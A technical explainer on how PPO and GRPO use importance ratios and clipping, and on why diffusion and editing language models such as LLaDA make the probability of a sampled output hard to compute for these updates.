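# Why clipped policy updates such as GRPO need the probability of their samples, and what to do when a generator cannot supply it

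## How clipped policy updates use the probability of their own samples

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are reinforcement-learning algorithms used to train language models. In both, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers at OpenAI published PPO in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024, and it has become especially popular for training models to reason.

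PPO and GRPO both multiply each piece of training data by a fraction: the probability the model now gives that piece, divided by the probability it had when the model generated it. A model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time can supply both probabilities with little extra computation. They are harder to get from many other generators. Diffusion models refine a whole image or text over many steps, editing models rework a draft, and some text pipelines pass an answer through several prompts before anyone grades it. Whether PPO or GRPO can train such systems depends on what the fraction is for.

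The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs. We write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$ under weights $\theta$. A *rollout* is one output produced for training, along with any record of how it was produced. The *sampler* is the whole procedure that produced the rollout, including decoding rules, prompts and edits. The *reward* $R(x,y)$ is the grader's score, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *advantage* $A$ is how much better a rollout scored than a baseline.

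### The policy gradient

The aim is to maximize the average reward, which for a single prompt is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

Differentiating gives $\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$. That is correct and useless, because the sum runs over every possible output. The way out is a piece of calculus: the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Substituting,

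$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_y \big(R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The gradient is now an average over the policy's own outputs, so a few dozen rollouts can estimate it. This is the policy gradient, and its simplest implementation is called REINFORCE. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction.

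The update differentiates only the log-probability of the output, so that is the one quantity the model has to supply. Because the reward doesn't need to be differentiated, the grader can be a unit test, a person or a proof checker.

These gradient estimates are noisy, and subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward $R$ reduces the noise. If $b$ doesn't depend on the output, subtracting it doesn't change the average gradient, since $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$. The difference $R-b$, called an advantage, then multiplies the gradient of the log-probability, so answers with rewards above the baseline become more likely and those with rewards below it become less likely.

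### Learning from another distribution's samples

The derivation assumes that the rollouts come from the current policy. Generating fresh rollouts for every update is slow, and large batches use the hardware better, so developers usually generate many answers at once and split them into several mini-batches, with one update for each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on these methods, gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. From the second step on, the assumption fails because the rollouts come from an earlier version of the policy.

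Importance sampling is the standard repair. Suppose the average of $f$ under a distribution $p$ is wanted, but the samples come from $q$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[f(y)]=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y)\right].$$

The fraction $p/q$ is the importance ratio. For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards 0 and 1. The sampler gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while the current policy gives each 0.5. The average reward under the current policy is therefore 0.5, but a plain average over the sampler's output is 0.2. Weighting the good answer by its ratio, 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, corrects the average to 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5.

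The identity requires $q$ to be positive wherever $p$ is. If the sampler never produces the good answer, there is no rollout to reweight. A language model's final layer gives every token some positive probability, so plain sampling meets this condition, but decoding rules that cut off unlikely tokens can violate it.

Even when the condition holds, the correction can make the estimate noisier. The variance of the weighted estimate contains the square of the ratio, so a few rare samples with large weights can dominate a batch. A common rule of thumb treats $N$ weighted samples as equivalent to $N/(1+\mathrm{Var}(p/q))$ unweighted ones. In the two-answer example, the ratio has variance 0.5625, so 100 rollouts are equivalent to about 64. That loss is mild, even though most people would call the gap between the two distributions large, but it gets far worse when the output is a long string of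 tokens.

### Clipping and the group advantage

Importance sampling by itself doesn't stop the optimizer from overusing a batch. If an answer did well, raising its probability always looks like an improvement on the data in hand, however far the policy has already moved. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by clipping. In the notation for language models, the ratio for token $t$ is

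$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy before the updates began. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of a quantity $L$ that depends on the sign of the advantage:

$$L(\rho_t,A_t)=A_t\min(\rho_t,\,1+\varepsilon)\ \text{ if }A_t>0,\qquad L(\rho_t,A_t)=A_t\max(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon)\ \text{ if }A_t<0,$$

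with $\varepsilon$ around 0.2, so that the band around 1 runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Once a constant, 1.2 or 0.8, takes the place of the ratio, the objective is flat in $\theta$ and that token sends no gradient.

Clipping removes a token's gradient on only one side of the band, depending on the sign of the advantage. If the advantage is positive, the gradient vanishes only when the ratio is above 1.2, where the policy has already raised the token's probability enough. If the ratio has instead dropped below 0.8, the policy has moved the wrong way, and the token keeps its full gradient so that the optimizer can correct this. If the advantage is negative, the gradient vanishes only when the ratio is below 0.8. The ratio can still leave the band, because clipping acts only after it has done so. One large step can therefore overshoot, and since all tokens share the same weights, updates on other tokens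 can push the ratio further out.

Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same probability-ratio objective without clipping or any other penalty averaged −0.39, which was negative because of a single task, in which a two-legged "half cheetah" learns to run. The policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units, so these results are weak evidence about language models, but the failure that clipping guards against isn't specific to these networks or tasks.

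PPO estimates the advantage with a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that predicts the reward to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, drops this network. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward measured against the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

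If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. GRPO then averages PPO's clipped expression over the tokens of each answer and over the group:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}L(\rho_{i,t},A_i)\right].$$

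The original version of GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model. Computing the penalty requires log-probabilities from both the policy and the reference model, though many later reasoning systems leave the penalty out. Group advantages provide a baseline, but the update still needs $\rho$.

### Two jobs and three probabilities

Differentiating the clipped objective shows where the ratio enters. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, write the gradient for one token as

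$$\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}\cdot A_t\cdot\rho_t\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The ratio appears twice. As the factor $\rho_t$, it is a statistical correction for sampling the token from an older distribution. It also determines the indicator $\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}$, which is 1 while the token is active and 0 once it is clipped. This indicator is a form of step-size control that turns off updates that have gone far enough. Zhang and colleagues removed each use separately, and in their GRPO runs the indicator mattered much more for stability.

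The correction and the switch can use different denominators. Hilton (2021) points out in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* that the correction must divide by the probability under the policy that collected the data, while the switch can measure distance from any recent policy. When PPO was run on data from several iterations back, performance degraded quickly unless the algorithm kept the two policies separate.

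So three probabilities are in play for every token, and a good deal of confusion comes from calling two of them "old":

- The sampler's probability, $\mu(y_t\mid\cdot)$, is the chance with which the actual generating procedure, decoding rules and all, produced the token. This is the proper denominator for the correction, and also goes by the name of proposal probability.
- The old policy's probability, $\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid\cdot)$, is what the training software computes for the token with the weights that were current at generation time.
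- The current policy's probability, $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\cdot)$, changes with every update. It is the only one through which a gradient flows.

The full correction factors neatly:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}.$$

PPO and GRPO as published include only the first factor, on the assumption that the second equals 1. This is true in the textbook setting, where the old policy is the sampler. In working systems, the generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, and anything that alters the text between the model and the training batch causes a larger difference.

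### A three-token answer

Suppose the sampler writes an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The answer scores well and gets an advantage of +1. After an update or two on other mini-batches, the policy gives the same tokens probabilities 0.55, 0.3 and 0.8. The clip width is 0.2.

| Token | Probability when sampled | Probability now | Ratio | Weight on its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
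| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The middle token's probability has already risen by half, so the token stops contributing to the update. The other two still contribute. GRPO would also divide each weight by three, the length of the answer. Because the band is proportional to a token's original probability, unlikely tokens reach its upper limit after a much smaller absolute increase. The middle token stops contributing once its probability passes 0.24, while the last one could rise to 0.96. Lambert describes this as a known failure mode, in which a rare token that begins a key reasoning step can lose its gradient just when the model should be learning to produce it.

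Suppose the system had recorded the middle token's denominator as 0.1 instead of 0.2. Its ratio would be 3.0 instead of 1.5, which changes nothing in this mini-batch because the token is already clipped at 1.5. But before any update, when every ratio should be exactly 1, this token's ratio would be 0.2/0.1 = 2.0, and clipping would discard it from the start. If the answer had been bad, with advantage −1, clipping wouldn't apply on that side, and the optimizer would push the token down with weight 3.0 instead of 1.5. If the system had recorded 0.4, the token would keep receiving upward pushes until its probability passed 0.48, double the intended limit. A wrong denominator therefore distorts both the weight on a token's update and the decision to clip it, and nothing in the objective would reveal the error.

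### Single tokens or the whole answer

The reward is for the whole answer, and the importance-sampling identity, taken literally, requires the ratio of whole-answer probabilities. The sampler gave this answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the policy now gives it 0.132. The ratio is 0.132 / 0.08 = 1.65, which is also the product of the three token ratios. With the faulty record, the ratio would be 3.3.

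Hardly anyone trains with the product of all the token ratios. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a product of so many ratios has severe variance, so practitioners settle for correcting token by token. As a rough illustration, if each token's ratio varied independently around 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the mean square of the product over 1,000 tokens would be $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. By the rule of thumb above, 21,000 answers would then carry about as much information as one.

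Token-level ratios avoid the explosion because each one corrects only for the choice of token at its own position. It treats the preceding text as if the current policy had written it, although the old policy did. This approximation is exact at the old weights, where every ratio is 1. It gets worse as the policy moves away from them, which is another reason to limit how far the policy moves.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, went back to the whole answer. Their method, GSPO, which the Chinese company Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models, replaces the token ratios with a single length-normalized one,

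$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the example it is $1.65^{1/3}\approx1.18$. With a clip width of 0.2, all three tokens would stay active with equal weight, whereas clipping the raw ratio of 1.65 would throw the whole answer out. In practice GSPO needs a far narrower band, because an average over a long answer barely moves. Zheng and colleagues clipped at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, against 0.2 and 0.27 for their GRPO baseline.

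"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" (GSPO) argues that token ratios add noise without correcting anything, because importance sampling works by averaging over many samples and each next-token distribution contributes only one. This overstates the theoretical problem, since a weight on a single sample is noisy but still unbiased, and the averaging happens across the batch. GSPO's own ratio is no better justified by importance sampling, because taking the $|y_i|$-th root breaks the identity that justifies the weight. For a three-token response with a sequence ratio of 1.65, the identity requires a weight of 1.65, but GSPO uses the cube root, 1.18.

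The experimental case for GSPO is stronger. Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a small subset of its parameters. After a single update, roughly 10% of the experts active for the same answer had changed, which made token ratios fluctuate widely. GRPO converged properly only with a workaround that replayed the old routing. GSPO trained stably without it and reached better scores for the same compute, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) found that GSPO's learning curves with and without its ratio weighting mostly overlapped, so the benefit may come from where GSPO clips rather than how it weights. *HISPO* (2026) objects that a single ratio for a whole chain of reasoning can't distinguish its stages.

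Using a whole-output ratio for a generator that has no tokens in a fixed order still requires the probability of the whole output. GSPO gets that probability by adding up token log-probabilities.

### Why left-to-right models make this cheap

An autoregressive model, one that writes from left to right, gets the probability of an answer from the chain rule:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

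A model that generates tokens in order, one at a time, can produce a given string in only one way. The probability of the string is therefore exactly the probability of that one sequence of steps, with no alternatives to sum over.

Sampling also computes every term in the product. To choose the next token, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, then draws one token according to those probabilities. Saving the probability of the chosen token requires storing one number per position.

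Scoring an existing answer under different weights is much faster than generating it. During generation, the model needs token 499 before it can produce token 500. Once the answer exists, every prefix is known, so a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) can process all positions in parallel, using a mask to keep later tokens from affecting earlier positions. A 32,000-token answer takes 32,000 consecutive steps to generate but only one forward pass to score. Training already requires that pass for the current policy in order to compute gradients.

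The denominator of the ratio is the old policy's probability of the sample. Many systems recompute it in the training software instead of using the numbers saved during generation, because the two don't agree exactly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that computing probabilities for 128 answers of 32K tokens each, with a 32-billion-parameter model, takes about $4.06\times10^{17}$ floating-point operations. This is the right order of magnitude, since the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token gives $2.7\times10^{17}$, and attention over such long texts adds a large fraction of that amount. In their own runs on much smaller models, skipping the old-policy pass saved roughly 15% of the compute in each step. For a 3-billion-parameter model on two H100 GPUs, one pass through the training data took 3.37 hours with GRPO and 2.85 hours with their method, which needs no old-policy probabilities.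 The saving is worth having, but an ordinary training run can accommodate the extra computation, so for an autoregressive model, dropping the ratio is mostly a question of efficiency.

### What fresh samples leave unsolved

If each batch is used for a single update and then discarded, the current policy is the one that generated the samples. The numerator and denominator are then equal, so the ratio is 1 whatever their value. *DeepSeekMath* reports that DeepSeek's original GRPO run worked this way, with 64 answers per question and one update after each round of sampling. Making one update per batch might therefore seem to remove the need for a denominator when a generator has no usable one.

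With one update per batch, the clip never activates, so the clipped objective does not limit the step. Zhang and colleagues saw GRPO collapse this way on Countdown, a small arithmetic game, although DeepSeek's run evidently did not collapse. There are other remedies for that problem, such as smaller steps or a penalty on drift, but a missing probability is harder to work around.

The ratio equals 1 at the moment of the update, but the optimizer uses its slope. Lambert writes the one-step objective with a denominator that the software treats as a constant, here in square brackets:

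$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]}\,A,\qquad\text{with gradient}\qquad \frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,A=A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The value of the fraction is known in advance, but its gradient is the policy gradient from the start of the derivation, which includes the log-probability.

On a first, fully fresh update, the middle token of the example has a ratio of 0.2/0.2 = 1, which one could write down without knowing the 0.2. But making the token more likely requires the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weights. In a language model, that calculation starts at the last layer, where each token has a raw score. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the sampled token's own score is one minus the token's probability, here 0.8, so the gradient can't be computed without the 0.2. If a generator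 can reach the same output by many routes, fresh samples still make every ratio equal 1, but the update needs the gradient of a log-probability that nobody has computed.

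## Why generation in several steps or by editing hides the probability of the output

Many generators, unlike a left-to-right model, can produce the same output through different sequences of steps. A diffusion language model may fill in the blanks of a sentence in any order, and an editing model may write a word directly or correct a different word to get it.

A *path* is the full sequence of intermediate states and choices by which a generator reached its output. When several paths lead to the same output, the probability of the output is the sum of theirs:

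$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_z p_\theta(y,z\mid x),$$

where $z$ runs over paths and $p_\theta(y,z\mid x)$ is the probability that the generator takes path $z$ and finishes with $y$. This total is the *marginal probability* of the output. If the grader sees only the finished output, the average reward depends on the generator only through the marginal probability, and this is the $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ whose logarithm the policy gradient differentiates. Computing one term of the sum is usually feasible, but there are far too many terms.

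### Filling blanks in any order

A masked diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks. At each step, a neural network takes the prompt and the text filled in so far, and outputs a probability distribution over tokens for every remaining blank. The sampler chooses one or more blanks and draws tokens for them. LLaDA, an openly released model with 8 billion parameters, works this way.

If the sampler fills one blank at a time, the path is the order in which it fills them. Write $s_t$ for the partly filled text before step $t$ and $i_t$ for the position that the sampler fills next. The probability of a path is then

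$$p_\theta(y,z\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} c_\theta(i_t\mid s_t)\;q_\theta(y_{i_t}\mid s_t),$$

where $c_\theta$ is the chance of choosing that position and $q_\theta$ is the chance of drawing the right token for it.

Suppose a network generates the two-token text "A B" by filling one blank at a time, and a coin flip decides which blank it fills first. If it starts on the left, it gives A probability 0.6 and then, with A in place, gives B probability 0.5, so this order produces the text with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If it starts on the right, it gives B probability 0.2 and then A probability 0.9, so this order produces the text with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The marginal probability of the text, over both orders, is the average of the two, 0.24.

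For any single distribution over texts, P(A)·P(B given A) equals P(B)·P(A given B). A perfectly trained network would therefore give both orders the same probability, and scoring the text along one order would be enough. Real networks satisfy the equality only roughly, so the two orders give different probabilities and the sum over orders is needed.

$N$ positions can be filled one at a time in $N!$ orders, which is about 3.6 million for ten positions and about $10^{507}$ for an answer of 256 tokens. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUEL* that the count is higher still when the sampler may fill several blanks in one step. Ten positions then allow about 102 million paths. Filling both blanks of "A B" at once would produce it with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, because tokens in the same step are drawn independently.

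The sum can be shortened, but not enough to make it practical. All paths that have filled the same positions with the same tokens share the same possible continuations. *FEROM* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to write the sum as a recursion. The chance of completing $y$ from a partly filled state is the sum, over the positions that could come next, of the chance of filling that position correctly times the chance of completing $y$ from there. This needs only one calculation for each of the $2^N$ partly filled states. LLaDA samplers commonly fill the answer in blocks of 32 tokens, finishing each before starting the next, so the probability splits into a product over blocks. A single block still has $2^{32}$ states, about 4.3 billion, and each requires a run of the network.

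### The probability depends on the sampler

Samplers usually fill the blanks where the network is most confident, rather than choosing blanks at random. This choice of rule changes the probability of the text even if the network stays the same. Turok and colleagues scored the same 1,000 passages of web text with a 110-million-parameter model under several rules and reported perplexity, the inverse of the geometric-mean probability per token. Filling one token at a time, the model had a perplexity of 21.5 from left to right and 22.0 with the most confident position first. Over 1,024 tokens, this difference compounds to a factor of about 700 billion in the probability of a typical passage. With eight tokens per step, the perplexity was 240 from left to right and 165 with the most confident positions first.

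A probability computed under one rule can therefore be badly wrong for rollouts that another rule produced. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang et al., 2026) describes this mismatch in existing reinforcement learning for diffusion models, where the rollouts come from a confidence-based sampler but the likelihood is estimated for the model's original, random-order process. The paper also notes that the token-level ratio used in GRPO is hard to define for these models. In the example, B has probability 0.2 if the sampler fills it first and 0.5 if A is already there, so B has no single probability at its position.

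The sum over orders is unnecessary if a fixed rule chooses the positions and only the tokens are random, because only one order could then have produced a given text with given weights. Turok and colleagues recover that order by replaying generation. They apply the rule, reveal the true token instead of drawing one, and add up the log-probabilities. The result is exact but takes one run of the network per generation step, while an autoregressive model needs one run for the whole text.

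Even this exact probability can change abruptly during training. The rule chooses the order based on the network's predictions, so an update can change the order. If a small update switches the rule from left first to right first, the probability of "A B" drops from 0.30 to 0.18, although the token probabilities have hardly changed. A system that computed the probability under the new weights using the old order would miss this drop.

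Su and colleagues examine LLaDA's released code closely and find that it fills blanks in a random order when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is above zero. The code draws a random candidate token for every blank and keeps the one to which the network gave the highest probability, so the order depends on which candidates were drawn. Turok and colleagues, by contrast, count LLaDA among the models with a fixed rule.

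The effect can be large. Suppose that in the two-token example the only alternative on the left has probability 0.4 and the only alternative on the right has 0.8. For A to go in first, the sampler must draw A on the left and B on the right, since the other right-hand candidate has a higher probability than A and would go in before it. This draw has probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and B then follows with probability 0.5. B can't go in first, because its 0.2 is lower than the probability of either candidate on the left. So "A B" has probability 0.06 under LLaDA's rule, a quarter of what it had with the coin flip. Reinforcement learning needs varied rollouts, so the random version is the relevant one.

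### Using one path in place of the sum

A training system can record the path of each rollout and compute the probability of that path, even when it cannot compute the full sum over paths. The path ratio, $p_\theta(y,z\mid x)/p_{\text{old}}(y,z\mid x)$, could then replace the ratio of marginal probabilities.

In the coin flip example, an update might raise the probability of B after A from 0.5 to 0.6 and change nothing else.

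| Order | Path probability before | Path probability after | Ratio | Share of "A B" rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left first | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.625 |
| Right first | 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.375 |
| Either | 0.24 | 0.27 | 1.125 | 1 |

The marginal ratio is 1.125, but no single rollout has that path ratio. The path ratio is 1.2 for a rollout that took the left-first order and 1.0 for one that took the other order. Under the old policy, the left-first order contributes 0.15 of the output's total probability of 0.24, or 62.5%. Averaging the path ratios with the old policy's shares gives 0.625 × 1.2 + 0.375 × 1.0 = 1.125, which is the marginal ratio.

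This holds in general. Given an output $y$, the old policy took path $z$ with probability $p_{\text{old}}(y,z)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, leaving out the prompt for brevity. So the average path ratio is

$$\sum_z \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y,z)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\cdot\frac{p_\theta(y,z)}{p_{\text{old}}(y,z)}=\frac{\sum_z p_\theta(y,z)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

The cancellation requires that the old policy could have taken every path the new policy can take. If a fixed rule chooses the positions, this condition fails as soon as an update changes their order. If the order is random, the condition usually holds, and weighting each rollout by its path ratio then gives an unbiased estimate without computing the marginal probability.

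Su and colleagues prove the matching result for gradients, the one that matters on fresh samples, where every ratio is 1. The gradient of the log path probability, averaged over the paths that could have led to an output, equals the gradient of the output's log marginal probability. In the example, the derivative of the log path probability with respect to the 0.5 is 1/0.5 = 2 along the left-first path and 0 along the other. The average is 0.625 × 2 = 1.25, which is the derivative of the log marginal. A recorded path is therefore enough for a valid update, provided the calculation covers every random choice along it, including the choice of positions.

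The path ratio adds noise to the gradient because it varies even among paths that lead to the same output. Su and colleagues show that the path gradient never has lower variance than the marginal one, and that the two variances are equal only if, for a given output, every path gives the same gradient. In the example, the path ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.1 around 1.125. That is small, but the ratio for a real path is the product of hundreds of such ratios.

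How much noise this adds depends on how evenly the probability is spread over paths. Su and colleagues took partly written programs with 16 positions left, few enough to compute the sum over orders, and compared the resulting gradient with estimates that need less compute. A single path drawn from the model's own distribution over orders captured much of the marginal gradient, which they took as a sign that one order held most of the probability. But 16 positions are only a small part of an answer, and orders have many more chances to diverge over a long one.

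### Clipping a path is different from clipping an output

The averaging argument holds when the ratio is used only as a weight, but it fails when the ratio is clipped, because clipping isn't linear. With a clip width of 0.15 and a positive advantage, the marginal ratio of 1.125 lies inside the band, so the output should still contribute to the update. But 62.5% of the rollouts that produced it went left first and have a path ratio of 1.2. Clipping replaces this with 1.15 and removes their gradient. The average clipped path ratio is 0.625 × 1.15 + 0.375 × 1.0 ≈ 1.09, which is below the marginal ratio.

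The update raised the probability of B after A, which affects only the left-first path. Once all left-first rollouts are clipped, no gradient raises it further. Clipping by path therefore stops the rise early, at 0.575, where the path ratio reaches 1.15. Clipping by output would let it rise to 0.62.

Clipping by path can also let through updates that clipping by output would stop. If the same probability had risen to 0.7, the marginal ratio would be 1.25, and every "A B" rollout should stop contributing to the gradient. But the right-first rollouts still have a path ratio of 1.0, so they would keep raising the text's probability.

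Clipping by path is still a cautious way to limit step size, because the marginal ratio is an average of path ratios and stays inside the band if they all do. But it also reacts to changes that can't affect the reward. Suppose an update raises the left-first product from 0.30 to 0.36 and lowers the right-first one from 0.18 to 0.12. The marginal probability is still 0.24 and its ratio is exactly 1, while the path ratios are 1.2 and 0.67. The optimizer would then discard or down-weight rollouts because of a change in the order of writing.

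### Editing erases its own history

A sampler that only fills blanks keeps every token it writes, while one that edits can also remove tokens. LLaDA2.1, which the Chinese company Ant Group released in 2026 in versions of 16 and 100 billion parameters, fills blanks and edits. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines the sampling rule with two thresholds. At each step, the network finds the most probable token for every position. If the position is blank and this token's probability exceeds the filling threshold, the sampler writes it in. If the position already holds a different token and the new token's probability exceeds the editing threshold, the sampler overwrites the old one.

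*Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) gives the official settings for the model's higher-quality mode as 0.7 for filling and 0.5 for editing. The sampler repeats these steps until no blanks remain and no more edits are due, then moves on to the next block. An optional extension also lets it revise earlier blocks, in which case the probability no longer splits into a product over blocks.

*Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) describes a model that overwrote a correct token while answering a reading question. The answer was 857, and the model wrote the correct "8" with low confidence, then replaced it with "6", which had probability 0.64 at that point. The finished text contains the "6" but no record of the "8". To compute the probability of such a text, one would have to add up the probabilities of all histories that produce it, both those in which the "6" came first and those in which it replaced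 another token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and one possible overwrite per position, a block of 32 tokens already has $10^{160}$ combinations of overwritten tokens, not counting the different orders in which the model could have written them.

The error from ignoring overwritten text is easy to see with two models. Suppose a drafter writes "A B" with probability 0.3 and "C B" with probability 0.5, and an editor then turns C into A with probability 0.4 and changes nothing else. The finished text is "A B" if the drafter wrote it outright or if the editor repaired the other draft:

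$$0.3+0.5\times0.4=0.5.$$

Scoring the finished text with the drafter alone gives a probability of 0.3, which omits the 40% of "A B" outputs that began as "C B". If "A B" gets a high grade, the update should also make the drafter more likely to write "C B", since that draft often becomes "A B". Scoring only the finished text gives "C B" no credit. The policy ratio can also be wrong. If an update raises the drafter's probability of "C B" from 0.5 to 0.6 at the expense of drafts other than "A B", the true ratio for "A B" is 0.54/0.5 = 1.08, while the drafter's own ratio for it stays at 1.0.

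### Changing lengths and paths that loop

LLaDA2.1 edits within a fixed row of positions. *Edit Flows* (Havasi, Karrer and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction. Its model starts from an empty or random sequence and inserts, deletes and substitutes tokens at random. For the current text, the network outputs a rate for every possible edit. Over a short time $h$, an edit with rate $u$ happens with probability of about $h\cdot u$. If the model can only insert tokens at the right-hand end, it is an autoregressive model, and if it can only replace blanks with tokens, it is a masked diffusion model.

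Once the length of the text can change, a token's position in the finished text no longer shows where it was in earlier versions. Even one edit can be ambiguous, because inserting a "t" on either side of the "t" in "kiten" gives "kitten". Havasi and colleagues use the change from "kitten" to "smitten" to show how many different sets of edits connect two texts. The shortest set has a substitution and an insertion, which can happen in either order, but the sampler could also delete all six letters and insert seven new ones. The timing of the edits is random too, so calculating the exact probability of the output would require summing over all sequences of edits and integrating over their times.

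This ambiguity causes trouble even in ordinary training, before any reinforcement learning. Havasi and colleagues avoid it by drawing one alignment between the starting text and the target for each training example, which fixes the edits that turn one into the other. This works because the training data supply the target and the researchers can choose the route to it. In reinforcement learning, the sampler has already taken one route to its output, but the ratio depends on the total probability of reaching that output by any route.

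Editing can also return a sampler to a text it has already passed through. A sampler that only fills blanks has fewer left after every step, so each path has at most $N$ steps, and the recursion over partly filled texts can work backwards from the finished one. If a sampler can insert a word, delete it and insert it again, its paths have no such limit, and in continuous time infinitely many paths lead to a given text.

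A sum with infinitely many terms can still be finite. Suppose an editor at "A B" stops with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes A to C, while at "C B" it stops with probability 0.5 and otherwise changes C back to A. Each round trip has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so an editor that starts at "A B" finishes there with probability 0.9 × (1 + 0.05 + 0.05² + …) = 0.9/0.95 ≈ 0.947. With only two possible texts, this calculation takes one line of algebra. In general, it requires solving a system of simultaneous equations with one unknown for every text the editor could visit.

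Loops occur in practice. Yao proposes a variant of LLaDA2.1's rule that turns doubtful tokens back into blanks so that the model can predict them again. In Yao's example of a football player's name, the sampler did this six times before the name settled. Yao's later version prevents endless cycles by limiting each position to three resets by default. The limit makes the number of paths finite, but the next step then depends on how often each position has been reset as well as on the current text.

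Bie and colleagues acknowledge that the log-probability of a whole sequence is intractable for their model, and they train it with an approximation based on a lower bound.

### When no randomness is left

The rule Bie and colleagues give for LLaDA2.1 always takes the top candidate. Without random sampling of tokens, the model always produces the same text for a given prompt. For that text, the sum over paths then has a single term, equal to 1, and every other text has probability 0.

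If the sampler is deterministic, its output has a known probability of 1, but that probability is useless for training. After an update, the ratio for the old output is 1 if the sampler still produces it and 0 if it doesn't. If the sampler fills a blank once the top candidate's probability exceeds 0.7, raising that probability from 0.75 to 0.95 doesn't change the step. Raising it from 0.69 to 0.71 may make the sampler fill the blank earlier, which may change the whole text. The gradient is therefore zero except at such jumps, where it doesn't exist. GRPO would fail even sooner, because all the answers in a group would be identical and get the same reward, so none would have an advantage over the others.

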